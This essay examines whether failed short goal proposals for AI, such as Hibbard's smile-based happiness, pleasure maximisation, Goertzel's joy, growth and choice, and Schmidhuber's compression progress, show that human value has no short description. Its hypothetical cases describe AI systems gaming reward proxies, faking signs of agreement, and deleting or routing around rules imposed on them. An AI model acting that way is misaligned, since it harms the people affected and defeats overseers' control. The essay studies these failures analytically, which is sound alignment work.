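# Do failed value proposals show that human value has no short description?

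## The thesis and the argument from failed proposals

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want, and part of that work is stating what people want. The complexity-of-value thesis holds that no short, direct statement of what to pursue would lead a powerful AI to acceptably good outcomes. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. One common argument for the thesis starts from short proposals that failed under scrutiny and concludes that all other short proposals would fail too. This argument could be weak even if the thesis is true, so the two should be assessed separately.

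One proposal is that an AI should make people as happy as possible. A critic objects that people also want freedom for its own sake, which makes it what philosophers call an intrinsic good. The proposer can reply that free people tend to be happier, so a system that aims at happiness will also promote freedom. Yudkowsky rejects that reply in *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article from 2016. A system with little influence might well give people a bit more freedom, since that makes them a bit happier. But for a powerful optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever outcome scores highest on its goal, the top-scoring outcome is a huge number of brains held at maximum happiness, which doesn't require freedom. Yudkowsky is applying what this report calls the third-alternative test, which checks whether a powerful optimiser could achieve the stated goal better in some way that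 drops the good the goal was supposed to cover.

Happiness fails the test, and critics have run other short proposals through much the same mill. Set out in steps, the inference from such cases goes like this:

1. P1, P2, and so on up to Pn are compact specifications, that is, statements of a goal that take little information to write out in full, with every term defined.
2. Each of them leaves out something that people value for its own sake.
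3. A powerful optimiser sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out, whenever the sacrifice raises its score.
4. So each of P1 to Pn would lead a powerful optimiser to an unacceptable outcome.
5. So every compact specification would lead a powerful optimiser to an unacceptable outcome.

Step 5 is the one in dispute. Steps 2 and 3 make up what we can call the omission objection. Step 3 also has its own mathematical literature, beginning with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021). *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models the loss from an incomplete goal in a world with limited resources. Step 4 also requires the loss to be large, which not everyone accepts. Even if steps 1 to 4 hold, there is still a gap in the argument, because step 5 covers statements that nobody has written yet.

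### What the thesis claims

Yudkowsky presents the complexity-of-value thesis as an addition to the older orthogonality thesis, which says that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, including making paperclips. Orthogonality only means that a clever machine won't automatically be good. If goodness could be written in ten lines of code, somebody could still write them. The complexity-of-value thesis adds that goodness has no description that short.

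He derives it from three propositions. One of them, intrinsic complexity, is that what people value consists of many independent facts, and that no simple rule generates them. He illustrates this with a programmer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, where the earlier answers never settle the next question. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After being corrected, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a human living in a perfect simulation. The programmer then explains that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is.

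The next proposition, incompressibility, covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no elegant principle sums up all these facts, and the second is that no simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an AI could bring about things that people value without containing a description of human value, and a short goal might in principle do so as a by-product. The remaining proposition, fragility, is that a small gap in the specification can lose nearly all the value. An AI with 950 bytes of an exact 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it.

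The thesis requires more than intrinsic complexity. Suppose human value consists of thousands of unrelated facts, but a rough summary of them secures most of what matters. Then human value would have no short exact description, but a short specification would still work.

Yudkowsky's truth condition for the thesis is much narrower than the slogan "value is complex", and nearly every phrase in it limits the claim. The thesis is true if, given feasible and acceptable ways of developing AI, there is no reliably knowable way to write down the AI's object-level preferences in a small amount of information such that running the AI achieves enough of the possible value.

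"Object-level" excludes goals that specify how the AI should find out what people want. In the comments on *Complexity of value* at Arbital, where the article first appeared, Yudkowsky defined a "meta" solution as anything that adds a level of indirection. His examples included coherent extrapolated volition, his earlier proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about ambiguities it notices. Such indirect specifications might be quite short, and whether they should count against the thesis is a separate question.

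"Enough" means an adequate share of the possible value, and the article mentions 90% or even 20%. So in the argument from failed proposals, a critic has to show that a proposal loses too much value, not just that it loses some.

The phrase "feasible and acceptable" rules out some short descriptions. A very small program might pick out human value by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. This program would not refute the thesis, because it would need an absurd amount of computation and would do terrible things to the minds inside it. "Reliably knowable", the easiest phrase to miss, rules out a short goal that would work but that nobody could recognise as the right one beforehand. Such a goal would not refute the thesis either.

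Earlier formulations lack these qualifications. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of description length. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, from 2013, makes the same claim, extends it to the idealised preferences that people would have after reflection, and lists fragility as a separate thesis. If the tiny evolution-replaying program existed, it would be a serious problem for both versions, since Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time and ethics, but it would not be a problem for the 2016 version. Someone who argues about "complexity of value" without saying which version is meant can therefore win or lose because of how the thesis is worded.

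The word "value" is also ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes "human values" as extremely broad and underspecified, and draws on earlier work that treats instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as different targets. Some of these could take longer to describe than others. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that people's present values are complex, but suggest that the values people would hold on reflection might be simpler and easier to specify. This suggestion is in tension with the 2013 MIRI formulation, which claims that the reflective values are complex too. The LessWrong Wiki similarly allows that only some human values may be morally relevant, and that those may form a tractable subset.

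### Measuring the length of a description

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For a string $x$ and a programming language $U$,

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U(p) = x$ means that running $p$ in that language prints $x$ and stops.

The eighteen-character Python program `print("7"*1000000)` prints a string of one million sevens. A million digits rolled on a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so any program that prints them has to contain them in some form, at about 3.3 bits per digit, or roughly 415,000 bytes. The two strings are equally long, but the lengths of their shortest descriptions differ by a factor of more than twenty thousand.

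A third string, the first million digits of pi, looks as disorderly as the die rolls, but a program of a few lines computes it. So an object can look like a heap of unrelated facts even though a short program generates it. Finding such a program proves that a string is simple, but failing to find one proves very little, and no general procedure computes $K$.

The measure depends on the programming language, though only up to a point. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives the formal version of the standard result, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

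$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter has the same length whatever comes after it. An interpreter of a few thousand bytes is too small to hide the difference between the sevens and the die rolls.

The theorem is much less help for a single object, such as human value. Somebody could devise a language in which one symbol means "a good future", and the shortest specification of value in that language would be one symbol long. The theorem would still hold, because the interpreter would have to contain everything the symbol leaves out, which would make $c$ enormous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) run into the same difficulty when they consider how likely a training process is to produce a harmful goal. If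 simpler goals are more likely, the choice of language can make the probability of any given goal as large or small as one likes. So anyone who claims that value is complex has to fix an ordinary language in advance. Yudkowsky does this informally when he asks whether a list of human goods would fit on one page of Python.

### Missing items and undefined terms

He had in mind the American philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of the things that people seem to value for their own sake. It consists of life, consciousness, health and strength; pleasure and happiness; truth and understanding; beauty and the experience of it; moral virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; a just distribution of goods and evils; a harmonious life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and reputation and esteem.

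In English the whole list takes about eighty words, or about six hundred characters, which is less than the 1,000 bytes that Yudkowsky allots to worthwhile happiness alone in his illustration. If human value is complex in the sense of the thesis, then either the list leaves out a great many things or its words need long definitions.

These are different claims, and the evidence for them is of unequal quality. On missing items, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports that almost any philosopher who has addressed the question will find their answer on the list. It notes one conspicuous gap, the value that some people find in wilderness or in animal species. Communion with God is also absent, but Frankena took it to fall under knowledge and love. The list looks close to complete at the level of headings. Adding nature would lengthen it by a few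 words, and even doubling it would leave it under a page.

Most of the length could be in the undefined terms. Frankena wrote of pleasures "of all or certain kinds", and a programmer would have to know which kinds. Political philosophers have long disputed what makes a distribution just. Muehlhauser and Helm make the same point with a rule that looks far simpler, that a machine should not harm humans. They point out that both "harm" and "humans" are ambiguous, and that defining harm as neurobiological pain brings back the problems of maximising pleasure. Yudkowsky compares hand-coding worthwhile happiness to hand-coding a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he regards as impossible. Eighty words are enough in English because readers supply the definitions, and in this respect English resembles the contrived language with a symbol for a good future.

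The number of goods therefore doesn't determine the length of the specification. Monism holds that there is one intrinsic good, and pluralism that there are several which do not reduce to each other. A monist could be right that only happiness matters even if happiness takes a million bytes to define, while a pluralist's five goods could be crisply defined in a very short specification. A commenter on the Arbital article gave an extreme monist case, arguing that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, people would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular written specification of that goal.

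This creates a difficulty for the argument from failed proposals. The omission objection in steps 2 and 3 identifies items missing from a proposal. Happiness leaves out freedom, so freedom is added to the list. Repeated often enough, this exercise is decent evidence for pluralism, but Frankena's list is already pluralist and short. The thesis mainly requires that the terms resist brief definition, and the omission of freedom is irrelevant to how long a definition of happiness would be. Step 1 has a related problem. "Make people happy" is short in English, but nobody has written it out with every term defined, so nobody knows whether it is a compact specification.

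The distinction between the two isn't perfectly sharp. In the imagined conversation about worthwhile happiness, the learning programs with high rewards are plainly a failure of definition, because few people would call that happiness. The perfect simulation could be classified either way, since one can say that simulated happiness is not the worthwhile kind, or that happiness is fine as defined and truth is a further good. The total length of the specification should be about the same under either classification.

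A description of human value could also be long because it has to include the exchange rates between goods, which Frankena's list leaves out. Cross and colleagues study an AI that values every attribute humans value but weighs them differently. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of two goods, people value a state of the world at $2a + b$, the AI values it at $a + 2b$, and resources limit $a + b$ to 10. People would choose $a = 10$, which is worth 20 to them. The AI chooses $b = 10$, which is worth only 10 to them, so half the value is lost even though the AI's goal includes both goods. But fixed weights for eighteen or so goods are only eighteen or so numbers, so exchange rates add much length only if the right trade-offs vary between situations in ways that no simple formula captures.

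### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from the failed proposals. The weakest is that these particular proposals fail, and the worked cases are enough to establish this if each shows an unacceptable loss. A stronger conclusion is that no known proposal works, which requires a survey of all known proposals. The strongest is step 5, that no compact proposal can work, including those nobody has thought of.

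Muehlhauser and Helm come closest to making the inference in print. They observe that defenders of rival moral theories have long produced counterexamples to one another's principles. They then ask what would happen if an all-powerful, perfectly literal genie enforced one such theory throughout the universe. If the theory were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that one ought to maximise pleasure, they conclude that the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. They call these cases "intuition pumps" for the conclusion that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They acknowledge that they cannot show that every existing moral theory would turn out badly, and they name thirteen they have not examined, which they invite readers to test. So even their claim about known proposals rests on an unfinished survey. They then turn to psychology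 and neuroscience in the hope of stronger evidence.

Others tend to state the conclusion more strongly when they repeat it. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* cites Muehlhauser and Helm for the result that human values are too complex for simple formalisation. This is a stronger claim than "difficult to specify", and their cases could not show it. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further, with a theorem that a truly safe policy requires more incompressible information than any feasible neural network could store for safety rules. That would rule out learned values as well as hand-written ones. But the proof sketch assumes that real-world safety consists of many independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos, which are "largely incompressible". Anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt that assumption for the same reasons.

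Yudkowsky himself is more careful about step 5. He concedes that, with so many different proposals, there is "no central demonstration" that all of them must fail. He expects them to fail mainly because very few long strings have short descriptions. This counting argument would apply even if nobody had ever made a proposal. He brings in the actual failures afterwards, as a cautionary lesson.

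## How the proposals of smiles, pleasure, and joy, growth and choice fail

Between 2001 and 2009, three AI researchers gave short answers to the question of what a superintelligent machine should pursue. Bill Hibbard proposed human happiness, which the machine would recognise in people's faces, voices and gestures. Ben Goertzel proposed joy, growth and choice, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed progress in compressing data. Pleasure is a much older answer. Critics often describe similar bad outcomes for such goals, with some tiny object repeated across the galaxy, but these outcomes have different causes. The causes matter for step 5 of the argument, because some of these proposals would have failed even if human value were simple.

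### Smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a machine that loves people. He didn't propose that it should make them smile, but that it should use smiles as part of its evidence about how they were doing. He had considered rules instead, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But rules are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

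In Hibbard's plan, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then build the trained recogniser into a more powerful machine as its source of reward, so that it learns to do whatever makes people happy. The machine would also predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, and Hibbard suggested adding measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing all this to one number. A machine that maximised average happiness, for instance, might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

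In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Suppose the training photographs show smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, and the programmers mark only the smiles as positive. After becoming superintelligent, the machine has to classify a smiley face the size of a molecule. A rule that counts it as a smile and a rule that excludes it both fit the training photographs perfectly.

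The number of rules that fit is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A concept can include or exclude each of them, which gives

$$2^{2^{65536}}$$

possible concepts. Each labelled photograph settles the matter for one image and so halves the number of concepts that remain. After $n$ different photographs, $2^{2^{65536}-n}$ concepts still fit, and no $n$ that people could ever collect makes a noticeable dent in that exponent. So the machine's verdict on a new image depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others, and this may not match what the programmers had in mind.

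Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he admits may be a legend. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified all 100 photographs held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

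Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. Yudkowsky (2006), in the mailing-list message *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general, and that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake. He also said that programmers wouldn't correct the machine in time, because a weak machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so they never get the chance to label one as an error. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he added that the early results would look like a success, because the weak machine would make real people smile.

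Hibbard also replied that a superintelligence's recogniser would surely manage distinctions that are trivial for people. But another of Yudkowsky's objections applies even if the recogniser never makes a mistake. A machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile will please people only as long as that is the easiest way to produce smiles. Once it has advanced nanotechnology, it can wire faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which people's agreement keeps updating the machine's definition of happiness, has the same flaw, since a machine could mass-produce the signs of agreement too.

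Both objections concern the use of smiles as an indicator of happiness. In the first, the machine is wrong about what a smile is. In the second, it identifies smiles correctly, but they no longer indicate happiness. Neither is the omission objection, because neither says that happiness leaves out other goods. An indicator can be unreliable however simple the thing it indicates is. If people valued only diamonds, a machine rewarded for whatever looked like a diamond in photographs might make cut glass instead.

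Hibbard's own safeguard, tracking the happiness of each living person separately, blocks part of this. The machine would gain nothing from making new faces, molecular or otherwise, but it would still gain from fixing a smile on every existing one. Adding voices and body language would make faking happiness more work, but a superintelligence could presumably fake those as well.

Hibbard's proposal probably wasn't a compact specification, either. His recipe fits in a paragraph, but the machine's actual goal is the trained recogniser, which might take millions of bytes to write out. If Yudkowsky is right, the case shows that a long goal learned from examples can fail. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid hand-written goals by training, but it isn't evidence that short goals fail because they are short.

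The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses smiles differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists a series of goals, each with what he calls a perverse instantiation, an outcome that meets the goal in a way nobody wanted. The following examples appear in a review article by Goertzel (2015). If the goal is "Make us smile", the AI paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to "Make us happy", it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

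The ban on touching facial muscles fails because it rules out one method and leaves a close substitute available. Moving from smiles to happiness is a bigger change, since it replaces an indicator with what it was meant to indicate. Electrodes might really make people happy, if happiness is just a pleasant feeling. Anyone who finds that outcome horrible must think either that it is not true happiness or that people also want other things. The kind of failure therefore changes between Bostrom's second goal and his third, although his examples read as a series of unlucky wordings.

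### Pleasure

A smile can occur without the happiness it usually signals. Aiming for pleasure directly avoids this problem, provided that the programmers can say what pleasure is. Muehlhauser and Helm examine two definitions and find that a powerful AI would build very different things depending on which one it used.

One definition of pleasure comes from neuroscience. Muehlhauser and Helm report an emerging consensus that pleasure is not itself a sensation, but a "pleasure gloss" that certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add to otherwise neutral sensations. An AI that maximised human pleasure in this sense could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel. It could also rebuild people's brains so that one convenient experience always carries the maximum gloss. Their example is lying motionless on the ground.

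The other definition of pleasure counts anything that functions as a reward signal, in a brain or in software. In a learning program, the reward signal is a number that the program learns to increase. An AI with this goal could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each making its number as high as possible. This outcome doesn't involve humans, whereas the definition by hedonic hotspots at least requires human brains, so humanity's survival could depend on how a programmer defines "pleasure".

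Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from people's dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing people value. The world of people lying on the ground supports that conclusion better than the world of trillions of tiny minds. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, can reject the tiny minds by doubting that they feel anything, which is an objection to the definition. The people lying on the ground do feel intense pleasure, so anyone who objects to their condition must think they have lost something else, such as their friends or their knowledge of the world. This is purely an omission objection. Hedonists dispute it, mostly in debates over the philosopher Robert Nozick's similar "experience machine".

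### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel proposed three goods, joy, growth and choice, after objecting that his own ideas left something out. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) was looking for a principle to guide the universe after technology had fundamentally changed the nature of life and mind, which he calls a Transcension. The principle had to be general enough to apply to minds quite unlike human ones. He also suspected that an AI that kept rewriting itself would be more likely to retain an abstract principle than a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans".

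He begins with "Cosmic Hedonism", the goal of maximising the total happiness in the universe. He says that defining happiness is a serious problem, though working it out could be part of the AI's task. But even a perfect definition would leave the problem he calls the "universal orgasm", which is that the happiest possible universe might be a single wave of joy in which mind, life and humanity no longer exist.

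So Goertzel adds growth, which he defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. The new principle, Joyous Growth, is "Maximize happiness but also maximize growth". It rules out unchanging ecstasy, but he notes that a universal orgasm would still be acceptable if the amount of pattern kept increasing. The principle also does little to protect people. Humans are far from maximally happy and, in his words, "basically begging to be transcended", so an AI that followed Joyous Growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones.

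He therefore adds choice. His principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth is "Maximize happiness, growth and choice", where choice means that sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation.

Goertzel admits that this "is not a simple goal", because the three parts can contradict each other and need weights. If $H$, $G$ and $C$ are the amounts of happiness, growth and choice in the universe, the AI would maximise something like

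$$w_H H + w_G G + w_C C.$$

He gives no values for the weights, and a great deal depends on them. Choice is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. The AI overrides people's choices whenever

$$w_H\,\Delta H + w_G\,\Delta G > w_C\,L,$$

where $\Delta H$ and $\Delta G$ are the gains in happiness and growth from doing so and $L$ is the amount of choice lost. If $w_C$ is small, people have little protection. If it is huge, happiness and growth hardly count.

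He considers a version that depends less on weights, in which choice comes first, and joy and growth only settle conflicts between minds. He points out that under this version every mind might choose to live alone in its own video game, unhappy and stagnant forever. He counts this against the version and returns to the sum of all three goods.

The terms need definitions as well as weights. Goertzel calls choice as much "a can of worms" as happiness, and refers readers to a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His definition of growth is more specific, but it leaves open how to measure the complexity of a pattern. If the measure is Kolmogorov complexity, random digits score as high as anything of the same length, so the AI could produce growth by generating random digits. If the measure favoured regularity, endless copies of something dull might score well. On Arbital, the commenter who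 doubted that people were ready to commit to any written goal allowed one possible exception, the view that complexity itself should be maximised, but even someone who held that view would first have to choose a measure of complexity.

The proposal also doesn't specify whose choices count. If $C$ is a total over all beings, an AI could replace eight billion people with a trillion digital minds that are happier, produce more patterns and get to live as they choose. All three terms would go up, so no set of positive weights would prevent it. Goertzel clearly doesn't intend this, since he says that the principle does not favour extinguishing beings without their permission. But that requires giving existing beings a special claim, which the three words don't do. Goertzel's later paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, narrows who counts by describing the goal as individual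 and collective *human* joy and growth, with respect for human choice.

Goertzel deliberately leaves compassion off his list. He calls it in a sense the root of all ethics, but thinks it follows from joy, growth and choice, because being good to others is generally an effective way to get them to contribute to joy and growth. This argument is clearly vulnerable to the third-alternative test, since a superintelligence would have many other ways to get what it wanted from weaker minds, or could do without their contributions. Goertzel's example is the small tribe, whose members gain from keeping one another alive and healthy. He concedes that the same reasoning yields only moderate compassion and works less well in a large modern society. It should work even less well between an AI and people who have nothing to offer it.

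Published criticism of the list seems to be scarce. The clearest outside objection comes from Philip Sutton, who, Goertzel reports, read an earlier version of the essay and complained that it left out the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel replied that he had omitted this value, which he named Nostalgia, because it didn't matter much to him personally, and that the universe is big enough to preserve the most important existing patterns and still have plenty of room for new ones. Preservation is therefore compatible with a great deal of growth, but an AI that maximises growth wouldn't necessarily preserve anything, because it has a use for the matter in old forests too. Goertzel says that he would side with growth if the two had to compete.

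Goertzel's 2004 list of joy, growth and choice is best described as an unfinished specification. He calls it a "minimal set" and says that it omits qualities he cares about. Goertzel (2002) had listed more values and admitted that they were imprecise and would often conflict. The 2004 list is shorter but has the same two problems. Until somebody defines and weights its values, nobody can say exactly what a powerful optimiser would do with it.

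### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's proposal is much closer to complete. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science, music and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). He proposed that the best goal for an AI is to get better over time at compressing the data from its senses. A good scientific theory describes many observations briefly, so an AI with this goal would have a reason to do science. Schmidhuber thought it would also have a reason to make art.

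Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested an easier way to score well. The AI could build devices that encrypt very regular data with a secret key and then reveal the key. Properly encrypted, the string of a million sevens looks like the string of die rolls, so the AI has to store it at full length. Once the AI has the key, it can replace the stored string with the key and a short program. This counts as a great deal of compression progress, although the AI has learned nothing about the world, and it can repeat the process immediately.

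Compression progress fails as a goal even though the term has a fairly exact meaning. It often accompanies science, but it is a proxy for science much as a smile is a proxy for happiness. It has done better as a theory of curiosity. In *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define how interesting an object is as the compression progress a learner can expect from engaging with it further. This definition concerns what is worth studying, and accepting it doesn't require anyone to make compression progress the goal for the whole universe.

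### Whether the failures have a common cause

| Proposal | What is missing or undefined | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness recognised in faces, voices and body language (Hibbard) | Which new cases count as smiles; a secure link between smiling and happiness | An indicator comes apart from what it indicates |
| Pleasure as the work of hedonic hotspots | Everything people value besides pleasure | A single good displaces the others |
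| Pleasure as any reward signal | Whether the minds in question feel anything | The definition is too broad |
| Joy and growth (Goertzel's intermediate version) | Any protection for existing people | A short list omits a good |
| Joy, growth and choice (Goertzel) | Weights; definitions of all three terms; whose choices count; preservation | The specification is unfinished |
| Compression progress (Schmidhuber) | Science and art themselves | An exact measure comes apart from what it stands for |

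These cases support a general warning about powerful optimisers. When a proposal is definite enough to test, its highest-scoring outcome is one its author would have hated. But step 5 is a claim about length, and most of the failures have little to do with length. The smile proposal would fail even if value were as simple as diamond. The hedonic hotspots are evidence for pluralism, but a pluralist's list of values can be short. Completing Goertzel's list would certainly make it longer, but nobody has shown by how much. Compression progress comes closest to meeting the requirement in step 1 for a short goal with defined terms, but it is only one case.

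One explanation could account for more of these failures. *Magical Categories* argues that when people decide whether an unfamiliar case falls under a word like "smile", they draw on their other values without noticing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. It could not learn from the pictures whether switching off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support and the question never affected how anyone would label the pictures. If every important word is like this, then any short list has long definitions hidden in it, and indicators and lists fail for the same reason.

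This is plausible for "choice" and for the sort of happiness that people think is worth having. It doesn't explain the people lying on the ground, because the definition of pleasure there was clear and the result was still terrible. It also fits the molecular smiley faces less well than Yudkowsky suggests. A living human face differs from a picture of one in size, chemistry and attachment to a person, and a biologist could write down those differences without settling any moral question.

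## The case that the failures generalise

Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital article that there is "no central demonstration" that every short proposal must fail, so the failed ones only illustrate what he already expected. How far they generalise depends on the reasons for that expectation, which come from a method of finding objections, the mathematics of compression and the evolutionary history of human wants.

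### The third-alternative test

The general test applies when a proposer replies that an omitted good A is a means to the stated goal B. The critic then looks for an option C that produces more B without any A.

Suppose a system's goal is happiness, and the goal omits freedom. On an invented scale, a prisoner's happiness is 4 out of 10, and release would raise it to 6. If the system can only open or close the cell door, it will open it. If it can also attach a device to the prisoner's brain that holds happiness at 10, it will do so, and will then have no reason to open the door. The goal is the same in both cases, but the system has more options in the second.

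In symbols, let $X$ be the set of outcomes that the system can bring about, and let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ be the amounts of freedom and happiness in outcome $x$. The system chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} B(x),$$

and freedom survives only if $A(x^*)$ is high. The proposer's reply shows something weaker, that some outcomes with more freedom also have more happiness. This is often true of the outcomes that parents or governments can bring about, so the reply sounds convincing. But $X$ grows as the system becomes more powerful, and $A(x^*)$ has to stay high the whole time.

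The test also works on proposals that Yudkowsky didn't have in mind. A commenter on the Arbital article disliked happiness as a goal and suggested giving AI life and liberty as its main values instead. This leaves out happiness. A powerful system could keep people alive with medical technology whatever their mood, even if, as the commenter might reply, happy people take better care of themselves and live longer. The system would also have no reason to treat a painful illness that didn't shorten anyone's life or limit anyone's choices.

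Six failed proposals are a small sample, but someone who holds the thesis can therefore also point to how the objections were found. If the same method produced the objections to all six, and anyone can apply it to a seventh proposal, there is some reason to expect an objection to that one too.

The method works only when a proposal omits a good. Once the proposer has added freedom and the rest of Frankena's short list, the critic has to attack how the goods are defined or weighted instead.

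The method also needs a judge who objects to what is lost. A hedonist can agree that none of a vast number of blissful brains is free and still call theirs the best possible world. Another judge might refuse to launch such a system today but admit that she could come to approve of it after long reflection. The test can't settle either case, because it only works out which outcome an optimiser would pursue, and people still have to judge whether that outcome is good.

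### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm use an imaginary literal genie for a similar exercise with whole moral theories. The genie gives its listener fifty years to prepare a consistent set of moral principles that covers every possible situation, which it will then enforce until the end of time. If the listener has nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told, in one case polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

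Muehlhauser and Helm think a very powerful AI would be just as literal. Besides the pleasure-maximising theories, they consider these:

- Negative utilitarianism is the view that one ought to minimise suffering. The AI painlessly kills everyone, since the dead don't suffer.
- Desire-satisfaction theories tell the AI to give people what they want. It rewires everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. This is easier than building a utopia, because one person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict.
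- Rules added from outside the AI's goals are obstacles to those goals. The AI deletes the code that contains them, or builds another machine that lacks it.
- Rules written into the goals can conflict, besides being ambiguous. "Never harm a human" gives no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

Negative utilitarianism fares worst because extinction follows directly from its goal of minimising suffering, an objection the philosopher R. N. Smart made in 1958. The rewiring result is easier to avoid, since a short amendment could count only the desires people have at the outset, although those desires would still conflict. An AI's ability to delete its rules has no bearing on how long a description of human value must be, because it could delete a million-page rulebook as easily as Asimov's laws.

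Muehlhauser and Helm compare the search for a moral theory with the search for a definition of knowledge, but their conclusion is modest. They write that "we haven't yet identified a moral theory" that would produce a universe people want if someone implemented it everywhere. The "yet" leaves room for a later success, and they recommend theories on which the good is what people would want under better conditions, for instance with full information. Such a theory would specify value indirectly, so its success wouldn't refute the complexity-of-value thesis. But it is closely related to the desire-satisfaction theory that had just failed in their survey, so they evidently didn't take that failure to discredit the whole family.

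### Counting strings

No survey can include theories that nobody has written. The counting argument can, because it applies to all strings of a given length at once. Suppose that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, which is 8,000 bits. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of that length. A string compresses to 990 bytes if some program of at most 7,920 bits prints it. The number of possible programs of at most that length is

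$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{7920} = 2^{7921} - 1,$$

and each of them prints at most one string. So the fraction of 1,000-byte strings that compress to 990 bytes is less than

$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79},$$

or about one in $6 \times 10^{23}$. For compression to ten bytes, the same calculation gives a fraction below $2^{-7919}$. There are simply too few short programs to go round, and no amount of ingenuity will produce more of them.

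The Arbital article says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. This is true, but the actual fraction is far smaller, about 1 in $2^{80}$, because ten bytes are eighty bits. The article's figure of 1 in 1,024, or 1 in $2^{10}$, is right for strings that shrink by more than ten bits. Yudkowsky's slip makes his argument look weaker than it is.

The overwhelming majority of strings are patternless. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* gives this as an example of an intuition that the definition of Kolmogorov complexity turns into a theorem. Applying the theorem to human value requires a further assumption, that the specification of value resembles a string drawn at random from all strings of its length.

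Unlike typical strings, the products of lawful processes often have short descriptions. A table of the planets' positions on every night for a thousand years looks random, but the law of gravitation and a few starting positions generate it to a good approximation. Before Newton, someone could have counted the possible tables and wrongly concluded that the real one almost certainly had no short description. Human value also has a lawful history. If the tiny evolution-replaying program that Yudkowsky excludes could exist, the specification of value isn't a typical string, and the argument has to be about descriptions that are both short and practical to run.

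Treating all strings as equally likely is also a choice. Yudkowsky counts a preference for simpler hypotheses among the foundations of good reasoning. One common way to formalise this preference is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. That wouldn't make a short theory of value likely, because long hypotheses far outnumber short ones, but the odds against it would be far lower than $2^{79}$ to one.

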